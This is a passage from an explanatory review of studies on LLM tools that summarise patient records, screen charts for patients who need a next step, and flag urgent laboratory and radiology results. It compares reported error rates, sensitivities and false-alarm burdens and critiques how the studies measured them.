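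VeriFact then breaks the patient's notes into short facts in the same way. For each claim, it retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best version. An LLM acting as judge compares the claim with these facts and labels it "supported", "not supported" (the record contradicts it or backs only part of it) or "not addressed" (the record doesn't mention it). In one of the researchers' examples, doctors had put a patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, according to the summary. According to the notes, the tube was for a planned procedure, so the judge labelled the claim "not supported".

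The researchers tested VeriFact on hospital summaries for 100 patients from a Boston intensive care database, some written by the original clinicians and some by an LLM. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements. Three clinicians judged each statement, and the majority label became the reference standard. On the LLM's summaries, VeriFact matched this standard for 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. Individual clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the final dataset, which is slightly smaller, with 13,070 statements. Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* gives the agreement in the published version as 93.2%.

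These percentages overstate how well the clinicians agreed, because most statements in the LLM's summaries were correct and correct statements are easy to agree on. The clinicians agreed on only 34% of the single claims from LLM summaries that at least one of them had labelled "not supported". This figure is bound to be low, since it excludes every claim that all three accepted, but it still means that they were rarely unanimous in rejecting a claim. A count of unsupported claims therefore consists largely of the statements that experts are most likely to disagree about.

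VeriFact was also poor at telling the two negative labels apart, and too often used "not supported" where clinicians chose "not addressed", so the split between inaccuracies and hallucinations in counts of this kind is probably less reliable than their total. Breaking sentences into separate claims can also introduce errors. One summary said that several tests, including a heart ultrasound, had found no heart or lung problem and no infection around the eye. The LLM turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound had found no eye infection, which makes no sense.

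VeriFact cannot detect omissions because it checks only the claims that a summary contains. No claim in Mrs Khan's summary mentions blood, so the judge would not check the summary against the nurse's note. Checking whether each fact in the record appears in the summary would not solve this. A summary has to leave out most of the record, so the check would flag thousands of facts, and somebody would still have to decide which ones mattered for the visit.

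The method also treats the record as true. If an old note contains a diagnosis that a specialist later ruled out, VeriFact may count the note as support for the diagnosis. If a patient is new to a hospital, the record is so thin that VeriFact will label many true statements "not addressed".

### ChatEHR's error rate

Shah and colleagues used a simplified version of VeriFact. They cut each summary into overlapping pieces of 500 characters, a few sentences each, rather than into single claims. For every piece, a search retrieved up to 200 similar passages from the record, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether those passages supported every fact in the piece. Gemini then sorted the unsupported pieces into hallucinations and inaccuracies.

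They applied this check to a 10% sample of conversations from 9 September to 1 December 2025, which included 719 summaries. The summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported claims each (0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies). Half had one or none, so the other half must have averaged roughly four. In the July pilot, 447 summaries averaged 2.49, and 44% had one or none. The difference is small and the users had changed, so it is weak evidence that ChatEHR improved.

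It is hard to tell how serious an average of 2.33 errors per summary is. Shah and colleagues do not report how long the summaries were, so the figure can't be converted into an error rate per claim. In one small sample, outputs from Duke's Scout contained about 37 claims each. In a summary of that length, 2.33 errors would mean that about 6% of the claims were unsupported. The average also counts a wrong potassium level the same as a note credited to the wrong doctor. The judge's instructions included a harm rating, from no harm to death, but the paper does not report the results.

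The real number of errors may well be lower. Gao and colleagues checked Scout with the prompts Stanford had used for ChatEHR, but they checked claims one at a time and used a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then reviewed by hand every claim in the outputs for five patients. The judge had accepted 170 claims, all correctly. It had rejected 17, but the chart supported 11 of those. Sometimes the judge had missed evidence that Scout had correctly cited, and sometimes it had rejected a fair paraphrase. Two of the remaining six were also true but lacked a proper citation.

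If the same share of ChatEHR's flagged claims were false alarms, its average would fall from 2.33 to about 0.8 per summary. Seventeen claims from another hospital's tool are too few to justify that correction, especially since the judge was different, but they suggest that an automatic count needs a manual check before anyone quotes it as an error rate. Shah and colleagues reviewed errors by hand to describe their types but do not report how often clinicians agreed with the judge.

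### What physicians complained about

Physicians who read summaries themselves report different problems. For *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), Kahl, Frieden and colleagues asked ten physicians at UC San Diego Health to try a summary tool from Epic, a leading American supplier of EHRs. Six worked in emergency medicine and four in primary care. In August and September 2024, they rated 208 summaries of recent patients' notes in a test version of the EHR and commented on 147. Two reviewers sorted the comments by topic, and a comment could be counted under more than one.

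| Topic of comment | Number |
|---|---|
| Accurate or relevant information | 71 |
| Missing information | 46 |
| Technical limits, mainly on length | 27 |
| Formatting | 23 |
| Confusing information | 20 |
| Irrelevant information | 17 |
| Too long | 6 |
| Hallucination or erroneous information | 5 |
| Slow | 3 |
| Redundant information | 2 |
| Bias | 1 |

Omissions were nine times as common as false statements. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the source notes. At least one of the five false statements was a serious error. A cardiology note described the narrowing of a patient's aortic valve as severe, but the summary called it moderate. Severe narrowing can be a reason to operate, so a physician who relied on the summary might have waited.

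The physicians' overall ratings did not show some of these problems. They rated 133 of the 208 summaries positively, but some of those ratings came with comments describing a fault. ChatEHR's user feedback deserves similar caution. About two-thirds of it was positive, but only about 5% of users left any.

### Why the two methods disagree

The San Diego comments suggest that omissions are the main problem, while the ChatEHR count contains none. Most of this difference arises because a physician reads a summary with a question in mind and notices when the answer is missing, whereas an automatic check starts from the sentences in the summary, so it can find false statements but not omissions.

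Physicians are also likely to undercount false statements. Kahl and colleagues asked them to comment on the summaries, not to compare them line by line with the chart, and a reader has no reason to comment on a potassium level that is wrong but plausible. At ChatEHR's average, 147 summaries would contain about 340 unsupported claims, but the San Diego physicians reported five. The tools differ, the San Diego summaries may have been shorter, and some of ChatEHR's flagged claims are surely false alarms, but these reasons seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

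The physicians probably undercounted omissions as well. A reader can notice that a fact is missing only if they already know it or find it in the notes. Kahl and colleagues say that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations, so the true number of omissions may be well above 46.

Some of the omissions came from the limits of an old tool, which used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, including the summary. One physician complained that this left room for just two notes. The tool also drew only on discharge summaries and physicians' notes from clinics and the emergency department, and it used the same prompt for emergency and primary care physicians, who need different facts. A larger context window should reduce the omissions caused by the token limit, but it would not have prevented the omission of the kidney transplant assessment, since the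 LLM already had the note that mentioned it.

To compare false statements and omissions fairly, reviewers need to look for both in the same summaries. Kahl and colleagues cite an analysis of 450 clinical notes that found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. They also cite Williams and colleagues' emergency department study, in which 47 of 100 summaries left out something clinically relevant. Omissions do seem more common than false statements, though probably not nine times as common, which was the ratio in the physicians' comments.

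### Are clinicians better off with a summary?

Clinicians also make mistakes when they summarise records. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated primary care records, and its reviewers found 11 errors in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. They rated the AI summary higher in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it was less likely to leave out something important. One AI summary gave a wrong reason, much like the mistake about Mrs Khan's scan. It said a doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the patient's blood sugar was worsening, but the doctor had raised the dose because the patient was tolerating it well, and nobody had repeated the blood test yet.

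In the Scout trial, twenty doctors, nurses and other staff in seven specialties each completed ten cases, five with Scout and five with the EHR alone. They could check Scout's output before submitting their work. The typical case took 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without it. Senior physicians who did not know which cases had involved Scout scored the results from 0 to 10. Accuracy was about the same, and completeness was 0.84 points higher with Scout.

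The completeness result and the complaints about omissions don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks were different. Participants in the trial filled in templates that listed what to find, such as the date of a patient's last heart ultrasound. With an open request for a summary, the LLM has to decide what is relevant. The trial was also small, and Scout's developers ran it at their own hospital.

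The benefit was less clear in a breast surgery pilot, *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*. Clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases and found 45% of the summaries not thorough enough. The pilot did not show a clear reduction in mental effort.

A much larger trial may better show how the summaries affect workload. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a plan to randomly assign 284 outpatient clinicians to work with or without Epic's summaries for 90 days. Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations, gives the planned completion date as 1 May 2026, but no results appear to be public yet. The tool can summarise up to 30 notes or 24,000 characters (roughly 4,000 words), so its users may meet the same kind of limit as the San Diego physicians.

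The trial's main outcome is how demanding clinicians find visit preparation, on a scale from 0 to 400. UCLA also plans to measure time in the EHR, job satisfaction, ease of use and patients' experience. None of these measures would show whether the summaries were accurate or complete. *AI Tool to Reduce Clinician Documentation Burden (Evidently)* describes a similar University of North Carolina trial of a different summary tool, with about 150 specialists. That trial also focuses on workload and has not reported results.

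## How well does AI screen charts for patients who need a next step?

Screening is easier to score than summarizing, because the AI gives one answer per patient and a reviewer either agrees with it or doesn't, while two doctors can write quite different summaries of the same chart that are both good. *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool to Triage* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of a screening tool in daily use, SCM Navigator, which is one of the fixed automations that Stanford runs on ChatEHR.

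In surgical co-management (SCM), a hospitalist, a doctor who specialises in caring for hospital inpatients, looks after a surgical patient together with the surgeons. The hospitalist might manage the patient's diabetes or heart failure around the time of the operation. Not every patient needs this, so someone has to go through the next day's operations and pick out the patients who do. At Stanford, the service covers neurosurgery, orthopaedics, and ear, nose and throat surgery.

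### From operating list to recommendation

SCM Navigator runs on the day before surgery and follows the same steps for every patient:

1. Ordinary code checks the scheduling data. It marks a case "Negative" if the patient will go home the same day, if the operation is outside the main hospital, or if an outside doctors' group, the Palo Alto Medical Foundation, is responsible for the patient.
2. The LLM, OpenAI's o3-mini, reads the pre-operative anaesthesia note and the list of current medicines. It sees no other notes or test results.
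3. The LLM applies written criteria. Any one of ten conditions or treatments, such as a past stroke, diabetes, dementia or a current cancer drug, makes a case "Affirmative". Four weaker grounds, such as having three or more other serious conditions, make it "Maybe". Everything else is "Negative".
4. The LLM gives its reasons, with a quotation from the note and the number of the criterion. A second call to the LLM puts the answer into a fixed format for the EHR.
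5. A hospitalist sees the next day's cases in a list, with the labels and reasons, and compares them with their own reading of the chart. They click "Yes" if they expect to co-manage the patient and "No" if they don't. After a "No" they can add a comment.

The LLM can't open extra documents or skip steps, so when the tool gets a case wrong, it is usually possible to work out where the error occurred.

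The published prompt has some weaknesses. Wang and colleagues list chronic kidney disease among their criteria, but the prompt doesn't mention it, so a patient whose only serious problem is kidney failure should come out as "Negative". The prompt also says that any history of high blood pressure makes a case "Affirmative", while well-controlled high blood pressure makes it "Maybe", but only if no "Affirmative" criterion applies. An LLM that follows these instructions exactly will never choose "Maybe" because of blood pressure, and will choose "Affirmative" for many patients with nothing worse than this common, well-controlled condition.

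If the record doesn't directly support a criterion, even because data are missing, the LLM is instructed to answer no and note that there may not have been enough information.

### The test on past cases

Before launch, Wang and colleagues examined 232 operations from December 2024 to April 2025. Two senior physicians and a medical student, all co-authors, read each chart and agreed on whether the patient was eligible. The team compared this reference standard with the hospitalist's original decision and with the output of five LLMs.

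By the panel's standard, the hospitalists picked out only 55% of the eligible patients, but no ineligible ones. With o3-mini, the tool found 91% of the eligible patients, and its specificity was at least 95%. The weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, found 23%. GPT-5 also found 91%, and the team chose o3-mini partly because it cost less.

The study design favoured the LLMs. The team refined the prompt on these same cases and described no separate test set. The panel also judged charts against criteria that the LLM had been given, whereas the hospitalists had presumably used their own judgement. A hospitalist who thought that mild high blood pressure needed no extra help could count as having missed an eligible patient.

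The published rates also imply different shares of eligible patients among the 232, about 56% from the hospitalists' figures and about 38% from GPT-4o-mini's. At least one set of figures therefore contains an error or comes from a different group of cases. Some of the gap between 55% and 91% is probably real, but how much is uncertain.

### Results in live use

SCM Navigator went live on 22 September 2025. By February 2026 it had screened 6,193 cases and flagged 1,582 of them, 1,429 as "Affirmative" and 153 as "Maybe". Fourteen of the 16 hospitalists took part in the evaluation. They recorded a decision in 1,077 cases, or 17%, and Wang and colleagues used those decisions as the reference standard:

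| Tool's answer | Hospitalist said yes | Hospitalist said no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 272 | 163 | 435 |
| Maybe | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| Negative | 19 | 571 | 590 |
| Total | 303 | 774 | 1,077 |

Both kinds of flag were meant to prompt a review, so both count as positive. The tool therefore had 284 true positives, 203 false positives, 19 false negatives and 571 true negatives. This gives a sensitivity of 94%, a specificity of 74%, a PPV of 58% and an NPV of 97%.

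Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues report 163 false positives and a specificity of 78%, excluding the 40 "Maybe" flags that hospitalists rejected. Since a hospitalist has to review those cases too, 203 false positives and a specificity of 74% are the better figures.

The sensitivity of 94% is more doubtful, because the hospitalists recorded a decision for 30% of the "Affirmative" cases and 34% of the "Maybe" cases, but only 13% of the "Negative" ones. Misses can only occur among the "Negative" cases, so the sample contains too few of them, a problem called verification bias. Scaling each row of the table up to all the cases with that label gives about 150 misses instead of 19, and the sensitivity falls to about 86%. The specificity rises to about 87%, because most of the unreviewed cases were "Negative".

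That correction assumes that the reviewed cases were typical of their label, which may not be true. Hospitalists have more reason to record a decision on a "Negative" case when they disagree with the label, and if they did so more often, 150 is too high. But hospitalists who gave no feedback may have worked differently. According to Wang and colleagues, many of them still used the tool as an initial screen. If they opened only the flagged charts, they did not review the patients wrongly labelled "Negative".

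### The 19 apparent misses

The researchers went back to the charts of all 19 patients whom the tool had marked "Negative" and the hospitalist had marked "Yes". The last column here is an interpretation of their findings:

| What happened | Cases | A real miss? |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria left out the patient's problem, for example active substance use | 7 | Yes |
| The anaesthesia note was missing or left out important conditions | 2 | Yes |
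| The note clearly met a criterion and the LLM overlooked it | 2 | Yes |
| A complication arose after the screening, such as very low blood pressure following surgery | 2 | No, nobody could have known |
| The outside doctors' group was responsible, and the hospitalist may not have seen the label | 3 | No |
| The patient met no known criterion, and the hospitalist may have clicked the wrong button | 3 | No |

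Wang and colleagues estimate that at least eight of the 19 were not misses. They attribute these to hospitalists' errors, patients of the outside group and wrong clicks, but their breakdown shows only six of these. Adding the two later complications would make eight.

They also emphasise that the LLM itself was at fault in only two cases. This matters for deciding what to fix, because a better model might have caught those two patients, while better criteria might have caught seven. The cause matters much less to the 11 patients who needed a hospitalist and got a "Negative".

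The criteria are easy to extend, but every new criterion will also flag some patients who don't need co-management, and hospitalists already reject about four flags in ten. Missing notes are harder to fix. *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record* (Miranti, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test in which an LLM looked for bloodstream infections linked to central lines (tubes into a large vein). The LLM had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 35%, which rose to 90% and 75% when the researchers supplied the missing clinical information.

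### Hospitalists as the reference standard

The hospitalists rejected 203 flags, and their comments show that many of the rejections had little to do with how the LLM read the note. In 30 cases, the patient was going to a level of care that the service doesn't cover, often intensive care after high-risk neurosurgery. In 22, the patient was under a medical team that the service doesn't work with. The outside group was responsible for 11 patients, but the data didn't record this, and 10 patients switched to outpatient surgery on the day. A few extra checks on scheduling data could presumably remove some of these flags.

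The largest group, 76 patients, met the criteria, but the hospitalist judged them not complex enough. The researchers read 30 of these charts, half from patients the service ended up seeing anyway. They concluded that the hospitalist had made a mistake in 12 of the 30, six in each half, for example by overlooking atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. The hospitalist chose not to co-manage one older patient with high blood pressure and prediabetes. The patient later needed oxygen, and the surgeons asked for a hospitalist.

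Wang and colleagues suggest that the tool did better than the hospitalist in some of these cases. That may well be right, but the reviewers were again applying their own criteria, and a tool that follows those criteria can hardly be wrong by that standard. Evidence that patients do better when the service follows the tool's recommendations would be more convincing, but the researchers leave this for future work. They report no patient safety events in six months of use, but don't describe how anyone looked for them.

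If hospitalists do overlook eligible patients, the live results contain two opposite errors. When the tool flags a patient the hospitalist overlooked, the case is wrongly counted as a false positive, which makes the tool's PPV and specificity look too low. When the tool overlooks the patient too, the case is wrongly counted as a true negative, which makes its sensitivity look too high. The chart reviews could uncover only the first kind of error. The researchers reread all 19 apparent misses and 30 of the false positives, but none of the 571 cases in which neither the tool nor the hospitalist identified the patient as eligible. Rereading the apparent misses without those 571 cases can raise the measured sensitivity but not lower it.

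The effect could be large. If 10% of those 571 patients had needed co-management, the tool would have missed another 57 people and its sensitivity would be 79%, not 94%. There is no evidence for 10% in particular, but the hospitalists had missed nearly half of the eligible patients in the past cases, by the panel's standard, so it would be surprising if they now missed none. Checking a random sample of the agreed negatives would show how large the effect is.

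The hospitalists also saw the tool's answer before giving their own. Someone who is undecided, or has 30 charts to get through, may go along with the label. This would increase agreement on both flagged and unflagged cases without making the tool more accurate. The 97% agreement on "Negative" cases may reflect good screening, or may partly reflect hospitalists looking less carefully after seeing "Negative". To separate the two, researchers would need to have hospitalists judge some cases before seeing the label.

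Clinicians' agreement with the AI also does not guarantee that a patient receives care. In an earlier report on ChatEHR, Shah and colleagues found that the service saw only 50% of the patients whom hospitalists had confirmed as candidates.

### Searching notes for signs of cognitive decline

A study from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, avoids one of these problems because clinicians had labelled the charts before the AI read them. Jiazi Tian, Hossein Estiri and colleagues, who published it in January 2026, wanted to find patients whose notes mention a cognitive concern, such as forgetfulness or a relative's worry about confusion, so that someone could offer them a proper assessment. The test used more than 3,300 notes from 200 patients, according to Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline*.

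The system writes its own criteria. CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), a page by the research group behind the study, describes five agents, which are copies of a small LLM (Llama 3.1 8B) with different instructions. One agent reads the notes and decides whether they contain a concern. A second reviews the cases the first missed, a third reviews the first's false alarms, and both suggest improvements. The other two combine these suggestions into a new prompt. The cycle repeats, with no human rewriting the prompt, until the system reaches its target or stops improving.

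The agents reached a sensitivity of 91% on the balanced set of patients used to develop them, half of whom had a cognitive concern. On a second set, with a more realistic 33% of positive cases, sensitivity dropped to 62% and specificity was 98%. Among 1,000 patients like those in the second set, 330 would have a concern. The system would find about 205 of them, miss about 125, and raise about 13 false alarms.

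CLAI attributes the drop to a "prevalence shift", meaning a lower share of positive cases. That can't be the whole explanation, because prevalence alone affects PPV and NPV but not sensitivity. One likely cause is that the agents had adapted their prompt to the first set of patients. The positive cases in the second set may also have been harder. The system often failed when a cognitive problem appeared in the chart's problem list but not in the notes.

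SCM Navigator had a sensitivity of 91% on past cases and 94% in live use, but the two figures aren't comparable because the reference standard changed. A panel's consensus set the standard for the past cases, while hospitalists who could see the tool's answer set it in live use.

Experts then reread the cases where the AI and the clinicians disagreed. They did not know which label had come from the AI, according to Live Science's *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor?*. They sided with the AI in 58% of all disagreements and in 44% of the apparent misses. If the clinicians had mislabelled all of that 44%, about 55 of the 125 misses would disappear and the sensitivity would rise from 62% to about 75%, still well below 91%.

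CLAI also presents the 44% as a sign that the AI sometimes detected patterns that human reviewers had missed, but these cases are closer to the opposite, since the clinicians had identified a concern and the AI had not. Estiri told Live Science that the AI applied the definitions more conservatively. It did not flag patients whose notes did not describe a problem with memory or thinking, even if a diagnosis appeared elsewhere in the record. An expert can reasonably agree that such notes contain too little evidence, but the patient may still have the condition, and screening is meant to find such patients.

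As at Stanford, patients whom both the AI and the clinicians overlooked still count as correct negatives, because the experts apparently reread only the cases where the two disagreed. All the notes came from one hospital network, so the results may not carry over to places where doctors write notes differently, as Karin Verspoor of RMIT University told Live Science. As of January 2026, no clinic was using the system.

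### How many false alarms are acceptable?

Another Stanford automation does its job, although its accuracy would be poor by the standards of SCM Navigator. It uses an LLM to search notes for surgical site infections, which hospitals count under national definitions. Miranti and colleagues tested it on 5,299 operations from 2023, after which staff had found 146 infections. The LLM flagged all 146, along with 1,576 patients who had no infection according to the staff, giving a specificity of 69% and a PPV of 8.5%. Many false alarms came from words that often go with infection. For instance, the LLM mistook harmless collections of fluid for infections and misread "discharge" as a sign of infection even when the note described it as bloody or watery.

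Without a filter, specialists would have to read about 36 charts to find one infection. With the LLM they would read 12, of which 11 would be false alarms. A false alarm takes them a few minutes to review, whereas a missed infection makes the hospital's figures wrong and can hide a problem in an operating theatre. Shah and colleagues say that Stanford designed the screen for high sensitivity and low specificity, and aimed for reviewers to confirm 10% of flagged cases.

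The workload fell by about two-thirds in this test, but the hospital already used other software to select possible infections for review, so the real saving is probably smaller. Tsering (2026) reported in *ChatEHR automation supports enhanced surveillance of surgical site infections* that a live pilot began in February 2026, and Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* now reports a 40% reduction. Sensitivity in the test was perfect (146 of 146 infections), but the true miss rate could still be up to about 2%, and the count excludes infections that the staff themselves had missed.

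Stanford's hospice screen looks for inpatients who may be suitable for end-of-life care. According to Shah Lab, it reads 600 charts to find 10 to 40 eligible patients and avoids 18 to 20 hours of chart review a day. It saves that much time only if someone would otherwise have read all 600 charts. A low PPV would be harder to accept here than in the infection screen, because a mistaken flag can lead to a conversation about dying. If the screen misses a patient, the hospital team caring for them can still make the referral.

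Feedback on the hospice screen was 81% positive, but it is unclear whether this is a positive predictive value (PPV). Shah and colleagues also reported 77.9% for SCM Navigator. That is close to its later overall agreement of 79%, which counts agreed negatives, and far above its PPV of 58%. Only 20% of the patients whom clinicians confirmed as suitable for hospice care received a referral.

When AI searches charts for cognitive concerns, a missed patient may go years without anyone looking, which is a reason to favor high sensitivity. But the system could end up reading the notes of every older patient, most of whom have no such problem. If 5% of 1,000 patients have a cognitive concern, a system with a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 98% would find 31 of the 50 and raise 19 false alarms. With the infection screen's specificity of 69%, it would raise about 290 false alarms, each leading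 to an unnecessary memory assessment. Whether missing 19 patients is acceptable depends on how many assessments the clinics can offer.

None of these LLMs gives a probability with a cutoff that staff could adjust to get more or fewer flags. The number of patients flagged depends on the prompt, the criteria and the model. GPT-4o-mini found only 23% of patients eligible for co-management in Wang and colleagues' test, but every known infection in Miranti and colleagues' test.

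A "Maybe" category gives staff some control over how many cases they review. If Stanford's hospitalists had ignored the "Maybe" flags in the live sample, they would have had 52 fewer flagged cases to review but would have missed 12 more patients, lowering sensitivity from 94% to 90%. Another option is to use two models in sequence. *Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records* describes a small, cheap model, prompted to let through anything that might be a cognitive concern, alongside the more expensive GPT-4o.

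Stanford could also label patients "Maybe" when the anaesthesia note has too little information, which would put them on the list of cases to check. These patients now get a "Negative" and a comment urging the hospitalist to review the case manually, but a hospitalist who reads only the flagged cases will never see that comment.

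## How are abnormal test results flagged and routed?

Laboratories were sorting results by rule long before LLMs existed, and those rules still decide what many clinicians see first. Suppose a man has a haemoglobin test, which measures the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The analyser produces a number, and the laboratory's software typically runs these checks on it:

1. It compares the number with a reference range, which normally covers the middle 95% of values in healthy people. For an adult man's haemoglobin, that is roughly 130 to 170 grams per litre (g/L). Anything outside the range gets a "low" or "high" flag.
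2. It checks for a critical value, one so dangerous that laboratory staff phone a clinician straight away. Laboratories set their own thresholds. For haemoglobin the lower one is often around 70 g/L.
3. It compares the number with the patient's previous result, which laboratories call a delta check. One purpose is to catch mislabelled tubes. If haemoglobin has dropped by a quarter in a few weeks, the blood may belong to somebody else, or the patient may be bleeding. The software can't tell which, so a member of staff has to look.
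4. If nothing looks wrong, it releases the result to the EHR without anyone in the laboratory reading it. Automatic release means that the number is probably right. A clinician still has to decide whether the patient needs anything.

Radiologists also route findings by urgency. According to *Automated Detection of Cancer-Suspicious Findings in Japanese Radiology Reports*, an American College of Radiology working group considers a phone call appropriate for findings such as bleeding in the brain. For a suspected cancer, which is serious but can wait a day, the group suggests an electronic notification may be enough.

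### Why an out-of-range flag is a poor guide

A 95% reference range flags one healthy person in 20 by design, and the chance of a flag grows with every extra test. If a healthy person has 20 independent tests, the probability that all the results fall within range is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so about 64% of healthy people would get at least one flag. The true share is somewhat lower because real tests aren't independent. Haemoglobin and the red cell count, for example, tend to rise and fall together. Twenty results is not many, since a single full blood count reports about a dozen.

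*Exploration of reasons for primary care testing (the Why Test study)* (Watson, Burrell and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of 2,572 patients in UK general practice. Patients had an average of 4.5 tests at a time, counting a full blood count as one. Only 26.6% of patients had every result within range, while 27.7% had at least one result very slightly outside it and nothing worse, and 45.7% had at least one that was definitely abnormal. A GP who opened patients' results first if any were flagged as out of range would therefore open about three-quarters of them first.

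Many of those flags were real signs of disease, because people who have blood tests are less healthy than average, but the clinician often already knew about the disease. Abnormal results were most common, at 56.4%, in tests done to monitor an existing condition. The auditors found a new or confirmed diagnosis in 6.2% of patients, and for 48.8% they could identify no consequence of the tests, not even reassurance.

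A flag can also be missing when it matters, as Stephen Rhodes's was. Some changes would go unflagged even with a correctly set range. If a man's haemoglobin falls from 165 to 135, both values are normal, but he has lost nearly a fifth of his haemoglobin and somebody should ask why.

### The same haemoglobin in two patients

Here are two invented patients, both men of 71, whose results arrive in a GP's inbox on the same morning:

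| | Mr Osei | Mr Bell | Can the laboratory's rules use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin today | 104 g/L | 104 g/L | Yes, both get the same "low" flag |
| Earlier values | 106, 103 and 105 over the past year | 142 six weeks ago | Yes, if the same laboratory did the tests |
| Diagnoses | Kidney disease with long-standing anaemia | Irregular heartbeat | Rarely |
| Drugs | Injections that stimulate red cell production | A blood thinner, plus ibuprofen since last month | Rarely |
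| Latest note | Feels well, kidney clinic happy with treatment | Told a nurse that his stools had turned black | No |
| Sensible response | File the result and repeat the test as planned | Contact him at once about possible internal bleeding | |

Mr Osei's result is within the target range of 100 to 120 g/L in British guidelines for anaemia in kidney disease, but he will get a "low" flag every time he has the test. Mr Bell has lost more than a quarter of his haemoglobin while taking two drugs that make bleeding more likely. Neither man's result is near the usual threshold for a phone call. A delta check may delay Mr Bell's sample, but if staff conclude that the blood is his, the result may well go out with the same flag as Mr Osei's.

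An AI system with access to both charts could put Mr Bell at the top of the inbox and Mr Osei near the bottom. To do that, it has to find the right facts in the record, which is chart review and can fail in all the same ways. If another hospital measured the 142, or the nurse never wrote down the remark about black stools, the two patients would look much more alike. Mr Osei's result would also need a fresh look if he had phoned that morning with chest pain.

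### Can LLMs rank laboratory results?

There appear to be few, if any, direct studies of how well an LLM sorts a clinic's incoming laboratory results by urgency, even though at least one British practice already uses an AI system to triage its results. The available evidence comes from related tasks.

The closest work to flagging and routing abnormal test results is the ranking of patients' messages. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) describes a test in which an LLM chooses the more urgent of two messages. In part of the test, artificial messages come with real EHR data, and the LLM has to use both. A standard sorting algorithm can then sort a whole inbox by repeating the comparison. For an inbox of 200 messages, an efficient algorithm needs about 1,500 comparisons, rather than one for each of the 19,900 possible pairs.

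The same method could rank laboratory results, but it wouldn't show where to stop reading. The number of urgent results varies from day to day, so the top result may be trivial, or the thirtieth may need a phone call before lunch. This is manageable for a clinician who reads the whole list. If a clinician reads only the first 20, the system also needs a threshold, which has to be tested separately.

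Other researchers have tested whether LLMs can interpret results, which is only one part of triage. *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* compared the models on 100 blood count reports, with a focus on blood diseases. DeepSeek R1's interpretation matched the final diagnosis in 92 cases and the doctors' initial suspicion in 80. Grok 4 matched the final diagnosis in 89 and the initial suspicion in 96, which the researchers interpret as a bias towards confirming what the doctor already thought. This bias would be a problem in a triage tool, because the most important results to move up the list are those the doctor doesn't expect.

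Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, gave ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 100 written teaching cases. Two experts scored the answers without knowing which model had produced them, and usefully included a score for safety. But a teaching case comes with a question and contains something worth finding, unlike most items in an inbox. A model that is good at finding interesting diagnoses may also find one in a routine case like Mr Osei's.

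LLMs have both understated and overstated the urgency of test results. In a test for *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), an LLM explaining a cancer patient's laboratory findings left out a markedly raised lactate, a sign that the body's tissues may be short of oxygen. *LLMonFHIR* describes an app that answers patients' questions about their records. The app's LLM sometimes called values excessively high when they were barely out of range. Newer models may make fewer of both mistakes. But the correct range for some tests depends on the laboratory's instrument and method, and newer models can't fully solve that problem. An LLM that relies on a range from its training data instead of the one on the report can misjudge even a clearly reported result. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a critical review of AI in clinical chemistry,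 lists inaccurate reference information as one form of hallucination.

### Finding the urgent imaging report

The evidence is much better for imaging, where the result is already text. Umeno and colleagues fine-tuned several small LLMs (gave them extra training on examples) to pick out high-priority radiology reports. They defined high priority as an unexpected finding of high urgency or severity (OC Academy, *AI Radiology Reports*). The best model had a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 89.8% on 176 test reports (ReachMD, *Enhancing Radiology Workflow with AI*, 2025).

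Half of the reports in the test set were high priority. The percentages fit 88 reports of each kind, with six missed and nine false alarms, which would mean that about 90% of the flags were correct. In a real hospital, a far smaller share of reports is high priority. If 20 reports in 1,000 were high priority, the same model would find about 19 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one flag in six would be correct. ReachMD describes the level of false alarms as operationally acceptable, but a balanced test set can't establish whether it would be acceptable in practice.

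The model did best when it received the report's findings and the name of the department that had ordered the scan. Adding the diagnosis made before the scan, or other details from the request, did not reliably help. Perhaps the department's name already provides most of the useful context, since a lung tumour is an expected finding in a cancer clinic but a surprising one in orthopaedics.

GPT-4 did about as well without extra training. Ish Talati and colleagues gave it a few worked examples in the prompt and tested it on more than 400 reports. Imaging Technology News' *Report Shows GPT-4 Can Detect, Classify Critical Findings in Radiology Reports* (2025) gives a PPV of 90% and a sensitivity of 87% for true critical findings, so it missed about one in eight. *Out-of-the-Box LLMs Flag Critical Radiology Findings* explains that evaluations of this kind separate true critical findings, which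 are new, from those that are already known or expected and those where the radiologist is unsure. The distinction matters because a follow-up scan of last week's brain haemorrhage still shows it, and repeated calls to the ward about the same finding would soon annoy staff.

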